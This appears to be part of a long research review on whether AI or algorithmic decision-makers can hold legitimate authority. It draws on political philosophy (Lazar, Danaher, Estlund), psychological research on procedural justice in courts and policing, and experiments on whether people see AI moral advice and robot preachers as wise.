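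Lazar himself requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent citizens must be able to work out whether those in power govern them legitimately. In one of his examples, a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders someone to pick up litter. The town did choose her, but she cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that she has no authority, because part of having authority is that people can know about it.

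One objection is that proving a decision right should be enough, without explaining how it was made. Suppose the company could prove that detaining the man was right but would not say how the algorithm reached that decision. Lazar replies that the proof would show only that the power served a good end. People also need to know which rules and evidence the system used, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it. The system may have reached the right answer by luck, or by a method so fragile that a small change in the data would have reversed it. And when a decision is wrong, there is no justification to give, even though that is when people may most need an explanation.

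Lazar also compares a community that relies on an opaque system to someone who lives by a horoscope and happens to choose well. She is less in charge of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why.

Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would take a drug that works over a less effective one that doctors understand better. Lazar answers that researchers can test drugs in trials, and that patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. He thinks no such trial is conceivable for pre-trial detention. That claim is too strong, because a court willing to accept some escapes could release a random sample of the defendants marked for detention and count how many fled. He also concedes, in effect, that opacity is more tolerable where people can test a system and trust its operators.

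Lazar thinks explanation is owed mainly to the political community. If the man really would have fled, he may have no valid complaint of his own, but his neighbours can still object to unauthorised power. Lazar separately requires that people facing an adverse decision be able to see the evidence and defend themselves. He doesn't think citizens need to understand a model's internal workings, and he allows some explanations to go only to their representatives, for example when publication would let people game the system.

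He is more pessimistic about the most advanced systems. In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he calls them "deeply, fundamentally inscrutable" and doubts that they could meet even the publicity requirement.

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher adapted Estlund's argument to warn about "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He worried that algorithms would make decisions on grounds that people could not understand, leaving them unable to take part in those decisions or contest them. Better performance does not remove this danger, and may increase it by giving people more reason to hand decisions over. Human review is a weak remedy if the reviewer judges worse than the machine. Like the skier, such a reviewer makes the results worse if he overrules the machine whenever he disagrees, and adds nothing if he never overrules it.

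### Opaque humans

Human experts are opaque too. A judge may not know why she distrusted a defendant, and the reasons she writes down may be rationalisations. If opacity rules out AI authority, it might also rule out the authority of courts.

Lazar answers that legitimacy doesn't require access to anyone's private thoughts. A court can state which procedure it followed, what evidence it heard, what rationale it gave and who appointed the judge. He thinks algorithmic systems could in principle provide the same kind of explanation. His standard is even-handed, because a secret tribunal of brilliant judges would fail it and an AI system with a well-documented process could meet it. He therefore has not shown that AI authority is illegitimate in principle.

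Danaher's worry about decisions that people cannot understand seems to apply to central banks too, since few citizens can follow how a bank sets interest rates and they do not elect its governors. Rost argues that such delegation works because a legislature can monitor the bank, assess its performance and take its powers back. An AI system that understood its overseers far better than they understood it would undermine all of these checks. The bail algorithm is far from that point, since auditors could check a program that makes one kind of forecast. Opacity is therefore the strongest objection against highly capable systems, which would also have the best claim to authority under Raz's thesis.

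Explanations and appeals still leave Estlund's question open. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by Abiri, gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a platform's use of power more legitimate, but cannot show why the company should have so much power over public speech.

### Sincere belief in an authority with no right to rule

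If Estlund and Lazar are right, a whole town could believe in the bail algorithm's authority and be mistaken. Sensible people who judge its accuracy correctly could make this mistake by accepting Raz's principle and never asking who authorised the system. Their approval would not authorise it either, because Lazar compares authorisation to consent, and consent is doubtful when people do not know what they are agreeing to.

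An AI system's perceived wisdom could even help hide the defect. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people normally authorise leaders conditionally, as rough equals who can judge them. If people believe a system is superintelligent, nobody seems qualified to resist its judgement, and they defer blindly. From outside, this might look like very strong legitimacy.

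Abiri expects more resistance. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis, because people also want rules they recognise, reasons they can follow and a way to challenge decisions. His main evidence is social media, which gave people far more ways to speak but still provoked anger about who set the rules. But those companies openly sought profit and few users thought them wise, so that anger is weak evidence of how people would treat a system they believed had better judgment than their own.

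The philosophical dispute also affects how to interpret survey answers. The man's neighbour may say that the algorithm has the right to jail him because it is nearly always correct. To find out whether she holds something like Raz's view, a researcher could ask whether an equally accurate program that a stranger installed overnight would have the same right. If she says no, her first answer assumed that somebody had authorised the algorithm.

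## What research on police and courts shows about fair procedure

Philosophers disagree about whether good judgement could make up for a missing hearing. Psychologists have spent about fifty years studying how much a hearing matters to the people who get one. They have asked litigants, defendants and taxpayers about the officials who decided their cases, and they have staged disputes in the laboratory. All of the officials were human. The central idea in this research is procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from what it decides.

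### Control over the process and over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started the field with experiments they published in 1975. They separated process control from decision control. *What Is Procedural Justice?*, by the psychologist Tom Tyler (1988), defines process control as "control over the opportunity to present evidence" and decision control as control over the final decision. Two neighbours who settle a quarrel over a fence by bargaining have both. If they hire lawyers and go to court, a judge makes the decision, but they still choose what evidence to present. If an official investigates the quarrel himself and then rules on it, they have neither, like the man in the bail case.

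Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and several ways of resolving them. They avoided words such as "judge" and "lawyer" so that the students would not just pick the system they knew. According to MacCoun's (2005) review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a strong majority thought it fairest for an advocate to argue each side before a neutral person who then decided. Other researchers found the same preference in European countries where judges lead the investigation, so familiarity probably doesn't explain it. People in Asian countries tended to divide their support between this adversarial arrangement and mediation.

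The students were willing to let someone else make the decision if they kept some control over the evidence. Thibaut and Walker argued that people want to present their own evidence because it makes a fair result more likely. On that view, someone who was already sure of a fair result would have little reason to want a hearing.

Tyler and Sevier point out in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* (2014) that Thibaut and Walker's own results fit this explanation badly. Adversarial hearings reduced the effect of a decision-maker's earlier bias, but they also skewed the evidence towards the weaker side, whereas an inquisitor presented it in its true proportions. In a later study, William Austin and Joyce Tobiasen found that people associated adversarial hearings with justice and inquisitorial ones with truth, and preferred the adversarial kind. If so, people sometimes choose a procedure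 they think is worse at finding the facts. That counts against the idea that a reputation for accuracy could replace a hearing, although nobody in these studies compared an ordinary judge with one who was almost never wrong.

Thibaut and Walker later proposed resolving scientific disputes in two stages, with an inquisitorial stage to establish the facts and then an adversarial stage to decide what justice required. A bail decision could be split the same way. The first stage would address the factual question of whether the defendant will flee, and the second would address the value judgment of how much risk the town should bear.

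In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the instrumental explanation by letting some people comment on a decision they could not change. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three conditions in a simulated job where an experimenter set their workload. The first group had no chance to comment. The experimenter told the second group that a demanding schedule was tentative, listened to their opinions, and then set one closer to what they wanted. The experimenter told the third group that the decision was final, but still invited their comments, listened, and calmly repeated the decision.

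The students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, but they had also seen the experimenter change his mind. Those who spoke afterwards are a cleaner test because their comments changed nothing, and they still rated the procedure as significantly fairer than the silent students did. Voice, the chance to put one's side to the decision-maker, therefore seems to matter to people even when it has no effect on the result. However, the students who spoke afterwards also felt more in control than the silent students, although the experimenter had told them that they couldn't change anything. Some of them may have thought the procedure was fair because they wrongly believed that their comments had counted.

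People want hearings in real disputes as well. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to save time and relieve its courts by sending smaller car accident claims to a short, informal arbitration hearing. Cases took longer, because the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% to 45% of cases, and hardly reduced the number of trials. When researchers asked litigants what they wanted, the most common answer was to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning. The programme was mandatory, so free choice doesn't fully explain the fall in settlements. But the fall surprised officials who had assumed that litigants cared mainly about money.

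### Tyler's model of why people obey

In Tyler's model, fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate, which makes them more willing to obey it, even when they dislike a particular decision. He thinks this is the main reason people obey, and that it is missing from the instrumental view, on which people obey authorities that get good results, such as catching criminals, or that punish disobedience.

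The model has four elements of fair treatment. People want a voice, meaning a chance to tell their side, and they want neutrality, meaning that officials apply consistent rules to the facts and explain how they did so. They also want respect, including respect for their rights, and to be able to trust that officials mean well. Voice and neutrality concern how officials make decisions, while respect and trust concern how they treat the people they deal with.

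According to Tyler and Lind, these elements matter because people infer from them where they stand in a group. By listening to a defendant, a judge treats him as a member of the community whose views count. Cutting him off suggests that he doesn't matter, which is insulting even if the judgment is correct. This would explain why Lind's students valued speaking even when it was too late to affect anything. It also means that fair treatment is distinct from accuracy, because an official could be right about everybody and still treat them with contempt.

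Tyler's best-known evidence comes from a panel study in Chicago, described in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He asked residents at different times how fair they thought the police and courts were and whether they themselves obeyed the law. Their earlier opinions of the authorities predicted their later compliance better than their earlier compliance predicted their later opinions. We would expect this pattern if perceived fairness affects behaviour, but MacCoun warns that such comparisons can mislead when the measurements are unreliable.

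Tyler and Yuen Huo later found that the results depended on whether "acceptance" meant accepting the outcome or only complying with it. They surveyed Californians about their encounters with legal authorities and calculated standardized coefficients. These measure how closely an attitude is related to one belief when the other beliefs are held constant, and zero means no relationship. Acceptance of the outcome was related mainly to trust in the authority (0.46) and fair treatment (0.32), and hardly at all to the fairness of the outcome (0.09). For compliance, the corresponding figures were only 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07. Tyler and Huo's explanation is that people can also comply because they fear force or punishment.

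Organisations may respond to having some control over enforcement rather than to fairness in general. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice*, studied chief executives of regulated organisations. Of the aspects of procedural justice they measured, only control was significantly associated with changes in compliance. Organisations complied better when their chief executives felt they had had some control over enforcement. This finding fits Thibaut and Walker's explanation at least as well as Tyler's.

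### How much accuracy matters

Most studies of procedural justice did not ask whether people thought the authority was usually right. Tyler and Sevier did, in a nationally representative 2012 survey of 1,603 American adults. Respondents said how often they thought courts convict innocent people or let guilty people go free, and how fairly they thought courts make decisions and treat people. Tyler and Sevier compared the answers with several measures of legitimacy. One combined trust in the courts with a sense of obligation to obey them, even when people disagree with the judge. The overall measure added beliefs about whether judges follow the law and share the public's values. The survey also asked how willing people were to help the legal system, for example as witnesses, and to refrain from violence.

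| Belief about the courts | Obligation and trust | Overall legitimacy | Supportive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| They treat people fairly | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| They make decisions fairly | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| They reach accurate verdicts | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| They punish justly | 0.06 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.14 |

The figures are standardized coefficients. Tyler and Sevier emphasise overall legitimacy, for which fair treatment matters most and accuracy second. But the measure of obligation and trust is closer to perceived legitimacy, and there accuracy has the largest coefficient, about as large as those for fair treatment and fair decision-making combined.

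The wording of the questions may explain part of that result. The trust questions included whether judges "put people in jail for no good reason", which is close to asking whether courts convict the innocent, so people would naturally give consistent answers to both. Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that people care about procedure but hardly at all about whether courts get the facts right.

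Tyler and Sevier also examined why fair procedure is associated with legitimacy. People who thought the courts were fair also tended to think they were accurate, with a correlation of 0.31. In their statistical model, this belief in accurate verdicts explains part of the effect of procedure on legitimacy, but the larger part is direct. A court that abolished its hearings might therefore lose support both because people missed the hearings and because some began to doubt the verdicts. An authority with a convincing independent record of accuracy might avoid those doubts, but people could still miss the hearings.

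Respondents judged the accuracy of verdicts without seeing an error rate. Those who trusted judges' motives tended to think verdicts were accurate, and Tyler and Sevier conclude that people see truth as coming more from judges' integrity than from the procedures they follow. A published record of correct forecasts might not have the same effect as trust in a judge's character.

The low figures for just punishment are weak evidence about moral insight. Tyler and Sevier measured just punishment with questions such as whether sentences should be harsher and whether the respondent supported the death penalty. Those questions measure views on punishment, and two people with opposite views could both think that judges are morally wise.

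### Does fair treatment cause obedience?

Someone who already respects a court may assume it acts fairly, so legitimacy may cause perceived fairness rather than result from it. James Gibson raised this objection in 1989, using a national American survey. He found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, and 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance of decisions. The correlation between perceived fairness and acceptance was only 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

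Tyler and Rasinski (1991) replied to Gibson in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*. According to MacCoun, they argued that Tyler's model predicts exactly these figures. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the figure for fairness and acceptance should equal the product of the other two, and 0.42 × 0.15 is about 0.06. But the prediction is the same if legitimacy causes both perceived fairness and acceptance, so the figures can't show which way causation runs. MacCoun thinks it almost certainly runs both ways.

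Nagin and Telep (2020) make a broader objection in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*. They see little evidence that policies which improve how the police treat people raise legitimacy and, through it, compliance with the law. They say their objection goes beyond the lack of randomized trials. They argue that people form their opinion of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, neighbourhood and family, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change it much. They also point out that laws against robbery and assault have an enduring legitimacy of their own. They still think the police should treat people fairly, for its own sake.

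Pooled results from 64 studies published or conducted between 1990 and early 2018 partly support this objection. People who perceived authorities as fair were more likely to see them as legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate were more likely to comply. Both of these links in Tyler's chain held up in studies that followed the same people over time. The direct relationship between fairness and compliance was weak overall and not significant in those studies. Following people over time provides better evidence than a single survey, but it cannot rule out a third influence, such as a law-abiding family, that shapes both their opinions and their conduct.

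More experiments now test whether fair treatment makes people see the police as more legitimate. Posch's doctoral thesis, *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, combines the Scottish policing trial with several randomized experiments on people recruited online in the United States and Britain. Posch concludes that procedural justice is central to how an encounter with the police affects their legitimacy. This answers the objection that fairness and legitimacy are merely correlated, but it does less to address Nagin and Telep's doubts about crime, because an online experiment can change what someone thinks of an officer without showing what that person will do months later.

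In 2022 David Weisburd and colleagues, including Telep, published a trial that measured both opinions and crime. They randomly assigned 120 high-crime places in three American cities to officers with intensive training in procedural justice or to officers without it. Observers found that the trained officers treated people more fairly, and they also made far fewer arrests. Crime in their areas fell by 14% relative to the comparison areas. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but their ratings of police fairness and legitimacy did not differ significantly.

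The trial is good evidence that departments can train officers to behave more fairly without losing control of crime. It is weaker evidence for Tyler's explanation, because crime fell without a detectable rise in legitimacy. The survey may have missed a small change, especially if few residents had met the trained officers. Something else may also have reduced crime, such as the lower number of arrests.

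### What happens when people lose

Peter Esaiasson and colleagues challenge a different part of the theory in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). They argue from a series of experiments that people's willingness to accept a decision depends far more on whether the outcome favours them than on the procedure. They don't deny that people notice fair procedures, but they think a government can do little to win over those who dislike a decision by improving the procedure. Similarly, three studies of American courts cited in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) found that people who disagree with a court's decisions tend to think the court less legitimate.

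Lind and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite in 1993. They studied litigants in nine American states who faced a real choice, with money at stake, between accepting an arbitration award and demanding a trial. Acceptance was more closely associated with how fair litigants thought the procedure was (0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

The way researchers measure procedure may explain much of this disagreement. A litigant who does badly may decide afterwards that the hearing was unfair, so his rating of the procedure partly reflects his disappointment. The arbitration figures therefore probably overstate what a better procedure would do. Experiments that assign hearings at random can isolate the effect of the hearing itself, but those that only describe a hearing may understate the effect of having one.

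Each side may also be right about a different kind of acceptance. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that a fair outcome matters more to people's satisfaction with a decision, while a fair procedure matters more to their opinion of the institution behind it. A defendant could resent his detention and still think the court had the right to order it. Esaiasson's findings are mainly about accepting the decision, not perceived legitimacy.

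Brockner and Wiesenfeld also found consistently across 45 studies that procedure matters most to people who think their outcome is bad, and that outcomes matter most when the procedure seems unfair. In the bail case, the man in jail has a bad outcome and would care a lot that he had no hearing. His neighbour, who feels safer with him locked up, might hardly notice. Most people in a poll of the whole town would be like the neighbour.

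A fair procedure doesn't make every verdict seem fair. Linda Skitka and David Houston found that due process affected how people judged a verdict when the evidence was ambiguous. When people had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair even if the trial was fair. It doesn't follow that they would accept an unfair trial that reached the right verdict.

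### Fair procedure as a way to pacify people

If people value a hearing even when it changes nothing, an authority can offer them one instead of justice. Courtesy and a chance to speak are easy to provide, and they may distract people from unfair results. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" for this reason, and connects the danger with the Marxist idea of false consciousness, in which institutions keep people from seeing how badly the system treats them.

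MacCoun describes a case from research on civil lawsuits. The lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse it because she wanted a hearing. So the judge staged one in an otherwise empty courtroom, where he wore his robe and had her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also once asked MacCoun how to make meetings with claims adjustors more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

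The plaintiff may have got a fair settlement, and she may have been right to value being heard. But she would probably have felt the same about an unfair settlement, which is troubling. Lind, Kanfer and Earley drew a similar lesson from their experiment. They told students that speaking would change nothing, yet speaking still raised the students' ratings. They expected the effect to be stronger when an authority hides that it isn't listening.

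People also seem to judge procedures differently after a decision than before it. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that before a decision, people preferred whichever procedure seemed likely to get them the best result. Afterwards, they judged the procedure by how well they had been treated. They may have learned from experience what mattered to them, or been making the best of a result they could no longer change, or both.

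There is evidence that fair procedure doesn't always pacify people. Huo and colleagues surveyed union members from different ethnic groups about conflicts with their supervisors. Those who identified strongly with their minority group and weakly with American society were no more willing to accept a decision when the procedure was fair. This group was small, but it is an important exception because the theory of false consciousness is about people who have reason to distrust the system. MacCoun notes that many of the strongest findings come from disputes between private citizens, where losing a case doesn't show that the whole system is unjust.

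MacCoun suggests that researchers could investigate the danger without first agreeing on what a just outcome is. They could compare what people believe about a procedure with how the authority reaches its decisions. If defendants think their testimony affects their sentences and it does not, they have a false belief about the court, whatever sentence they deserve. Most research on procedural justice records only what people believe.

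### Authorities that already held hearings

The courts in these studies already had lawyers, rules of evidence and appeals. When Tyler and Sevier's respondents said how often courts let people tell their side, they were comparing better and worse versions of a system that is supposed to let everyone do so. Their answers can indicate how slightly more or less fairness would affect legitimacy, but not what would happen if a court abolished hearings altogether. Support might fall gradually as procedures got worse, or it might collapse when people discovered they had no way to object.

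People also expect more procedure when more is at stake. MacCoun and Tyler found in 1988 that citizens strongly preferred a unanimous jury of twelve, but were content with a judge or a smaller jury for trivial cases such as shoplifting. People might accept a small fine without a hearing but object to months in jail without one.

These authorities also didn't claim exceptional wisdom. Even people who think courts seldom make mistakes are thinking of ordinary judges. So the survey evidence can't show whether a hearing matters less when the decision-maker seems almost always right.

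A laboratory experiment by Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind, published in 1998, addresses that question more directly. They found that voice affected people's judgments less when they already knew whether the authority was trustworthy. Lind and van den Bos argue that people use fair procedure as a clue to an authority's motives when they lack better evidence, so someone who is sure that a judge means well needs the clue less.

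This partly supports the prediction that people would accept perceived wisdom as a substitute for procedure. But voice also mattered less when people knew that the authority was untrustworthy, presumably because they no longer expected a hearing to do any good. MacCoun also notes that concern about procedure weakens in such experiments but rarely disappears. And trustworthiness is different from good judgement, since an authority that is excellent at predicting who will flee may not care what happens to the people it jails.

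If Tyler and Lind are right about why voice matters, who is listening also matters. Several studies have found that people care more about fair treatment when it comes from a member of their own group. A hearing before a judge can show a defendant that he still belongs to the community. Researchers have begun to test directly whether a hearing before a machine could do the same.

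## Whether people regard AI as wise

People would accept an AI's wisdom in place of a hearing only if they believed the AI was wise. A track record could persuade them that it was accurate, but moral questions often have no agreed answers to check its judgments against. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program that learned from one ethicist's judgments. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and ethicists often disagree, even about general principles. People who credit an AI with moral insight must therefore be relying on something else, such as how good its advice sounds or what kind of thing they think it is.

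### Moral advice from an unnamed source

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, collected ten pairs of short answers explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course wrote one answer in each pair, and GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT, wrote the other. The researchers picked the best student answers from a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first attempts.

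A group of 286 American adults read the pairs without being told that a machine had written anything, and only seven guessed. For each pair, participants compared the answers or their writers on ten qualities, and could say they had no preference. They favoured GPT-4 on seven qualities, including intelligence, virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. The results did not differ significantly for compassion, emotion or bias.

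These questions come close to measuring perceived wisdom. Readers did not know who the writer was, and they favored GPT-4 much more on some questions than on others. On a scale where 10 would mean that a participant chose GPT-4 every time, its average lead was about 3 for intelligence but only 1.2 for virtue.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written half of the answers. About 80% of participants could identify the chatbot's answers more than half the time. Participants had just preferred a computer's moral judgments to those of humans. But when asked about AI in general, they were fairly unwilling to consult a chatbot on moral questions (2.4 out of 5) and doubted that a computer could ever surpass humans in moral intelligence (2.6 out of 5).

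In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues used a harder comparison than undergraduates, Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, which reported on an early version, 900 online evaluators rated advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out that the evaluators did not know who had written the advice, and warn that some of the columns appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model may have learned from them.

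The result extends to columnists other than Appiah. For *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took fifty questions from ten advice columns. Their 404 participants found ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American that people who read quickly may miss the point of an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. This is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4o is wiser than Appiah. The objection matters less to researchers studying perceived wisdom, who want to know the crowd's opinion. But a first impression of one answer is different from a reputation, which people form over years and after seeing how the advice turned out.

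Participants may also have been responding to style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues this. GPT-4's answers were somewhat longer than the students', and about 70% of participants later said that length and word choice distinguished the two. If people mistake fluent prose for moral insight, an AI could seem wise just by writing well. This would not help the bail algorithm, which writes no prose.

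### When people know that the adviser is a machine

Meincke and colleagues tried to remove the difference in style by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. In a pilot study, 17 academics and clergy, along with MBA students and people recruited online, judged Appiah's and GPT-4's advice without knowing the source. They rated both about equally useful and, when forced to choose, picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

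For the main experiment, the researchers randomly divided 642 people into three groups and gave each person five dilemmas from the column.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

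The jump from 27% to 47% suggests that people view AI advice more favorably once they read it. However, the question also changed, and someone can find an answer useful and still wish it had come from a person. The other comparison is easier to interpret because only the labels differ. Knowing the source lowered the AI's result by about seven percentage points, a real but modest drop.

In four of the twenty dilemmas, people were less inclined to choose the AI after reading its advice. These were less emotional questions, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

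People can also follow an adviser they don't especially trust. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave participants advice on everyday choices between selfish and generous behaviour. Participants trusted human advisers more but changed their minds just as much when the advice came from a language model. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a larger study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found that people generally trusted human advisers more, yet tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice.

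Landes and colleagues then tested why people changed their minds. In one experiment, the model first gave either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. Neither this record nor participants' trust in the model affected how persuasive its later advice was. In another, recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than recommendations with none, though absurd reasons may have put people off. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately, by whether it seems good enough.

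This result fits poorly with the idea that people obey AI because they think it wise. On Weber's account, followers look for proof of a leader's gift, but these participants had evidence of the adviser's quality and hardly used it. The result fits equally poorly with the view that people always insist on reasons. However, the choices were minor, and participants could ignore the advice without penalty.

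People's trust in an AI adviser also depends on how it reasons about moral questions. Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people distrust utilitarian advisers, who favour whatever produces the best total result, and that they expect AI advisers to be utilitarian. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says trust is "about whether people feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning the AI uses", as well as about accuracy. The bail algorithm's defenders have to argue that ninety-five correct detentions justify five wrong ones. That is utilitarian reasoning, so the usual argument for the system may make it seem less wise.

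Most of these detailed results concern GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. The experiments by Meincke and colleagues appeared in 2026 but used GPT-4. In *A moral Turing test*, which Google DeepMind posted in August 2026, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Overall, they agreed no more with one source's justifications than with the other's. So better models have not simply widened the lead that Aharoni and colleagues found, although the two studies used different material and questions.

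### Robot preachers

Religious authority depends more openly than most kinds of authority on a belief in special insight, so it is a demanding test of whether people will credit a machine with such insight. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) begins with a study at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where Mindar, a robot designed to look like the Buddhist deity of mercy, gives sermons. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher, paid them 1,000 yen each, and invited them to give some of it to the temple. The share who donated was 68% among those who had heard Mindar and 80% among those who had heard a human.

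Visitors chose which building to enter, and Mindar's audience was less religious to begin with. Only 39% believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's audience. The difference in donations remained when the researchers took this into account, but the two preachers also gave different sermons.

A second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, solved both problems. The researchers randomly chose whether a robot or a human would preach each day, and both gave the same sermon, from the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 participants rated the robot more than a point less credible than the human on a five-point scale. Those who heard the robot gave less money, were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple, and rated the temple itself 0.8 points less credible. A court that handed bail decisions to an algorithm might likewise damage its own reputation, whatever people thought of the algorithm.

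Jackson and colleagues explain this with a theory that people are more convincing when they back up their beliefs with risk or sacrifice. Someone who says that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe becomes more convincing by eating it. Celibacy and fasting make a priest more convincing in the same way, since few people would accept them for a faith they didn't hold. A robot has no appetite, so fasting would not show that it believed. In a third experiment, 274 American Christians read a sermon online, and half of them learned that an advanced AI program had written it. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that this half found the sermon less credible because they thought a program was less able to think or feel like a human.

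The credibility measure makes the robots look worse than they otherwise might. One of its four questions asked whether the preacher believed the sermon, and two asked whether religion led the preacher to treat others well. These questions measure sincerity more than wisdom, so a robot could hardly do well on them, however profound its sermon. But the robots also did worse on donations and flyers, which didn't depend on that scale.

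Mindar also repeats a fixed performance, whereas a chatbot can answer a worshipper's questions. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes how displays of emotion, personal views and confidence lead users to see a language model as more human. If robots lack credibility because they seem mindless, a chatbot that seems to have a mind might be more credible, although it would still have given up nothing for its beliefs.

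### Religious people and religious language

Religious belief might also make people more open to AI. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 people. Participants who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations on matters such as food, mutual funds and dental procedures. The researchers attributed this to people feeling small and being reminded that humans make mistakes. On this account, people become more open to AI because human advisers seem less wise, not because AI seems wiser.

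Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments and found the evidence "less compelling" than the original paper suggested. FORRT's atlas of replications lists this as a failed replication, with effects that did not differ statistically from zero. Karataş and Cutright (2024) answered in *Reply to Moore et al* that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and the original paper also had data on the use of automated financial advisers in 21 countries. Still, the effect did not appear in five close repetitions, so it is a poor basis for predicting how believers will treat AI.

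Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in 2025 for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026). Those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two samples. This seems to be mainly because religious people ask everyone for moral advice more often, including friends and family.

A belief that chatbots are "trusted authorities" on moral questions explained a smaller part of the relationship. In the second sample, however, religious people were not significantly more likely to believe this once the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics. *God or the machine* (2026) found that more religious people had more negative attitudes towards AI. Both findings can be true, since people often use things they disapprove of. Zheng and colleagues mention an AI "priest" on Catholic.com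 that lost its clerical title within two days of launch, after a public backlash.

People also use religious language about algorithms in non-religious settings. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) studied tweets containing that phrase. One traveller felt blessed to get an empty row on a long flight. Others were pleased with what appeared in their feeds, a post that went viral or the jobs a gig-work app had offered them. Singler treats the phrase as part of a wider habit, found even among avowed atheists, of talking about AI as if it were a god. In *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, Evolvi (2023) reads the phrase as giving AI a quasi-magical character, which is hard to reconcile with Weber's theory of disenchantment.

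The phrase fits the bail case in one respect, since a blessing comes without reasons and nobody appeals against it. But the people who call themselves blessed have just got something they wanted, so their gratitude may be a response to outcome favourability. Many are surely joking, too. To learn whether they think the algorithm is wise, a researcher would have to ask them again after it had buried their posts or given the good jobs to someone else.

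### Why admired advice can lose its force

The studies of advice and the studies of preachers mostly measure different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Aharoni and colleagues asked readers about the quality of a text they thought a human had written. Jackson and colleagues studied whether people would commit to a religion after hearing from a preacher they knew was a machine. Someone can think a sermon is excellent and still not want to be led by whatever wrote it.

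How much less people value something when they know a machine produced it also seems to depend on what they want from it. Readers of an advice column want a useful answer, and it stays mostly useful after they learn that GPT-4 wrote it. Worshippers, however, want a preacher who shares their faith. Zheng and colleagues cite two studies that suggest people also care whether sympathy comes from a human. Wenger and colleagues found in 2026 that people rated an AI's empathy higher than a human's but chose to receive the human's. Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that AI could make people feel heard, but less so when they knew it was AI. These findings make it less likely that a hearing before a chatbot would satisfy defendants.

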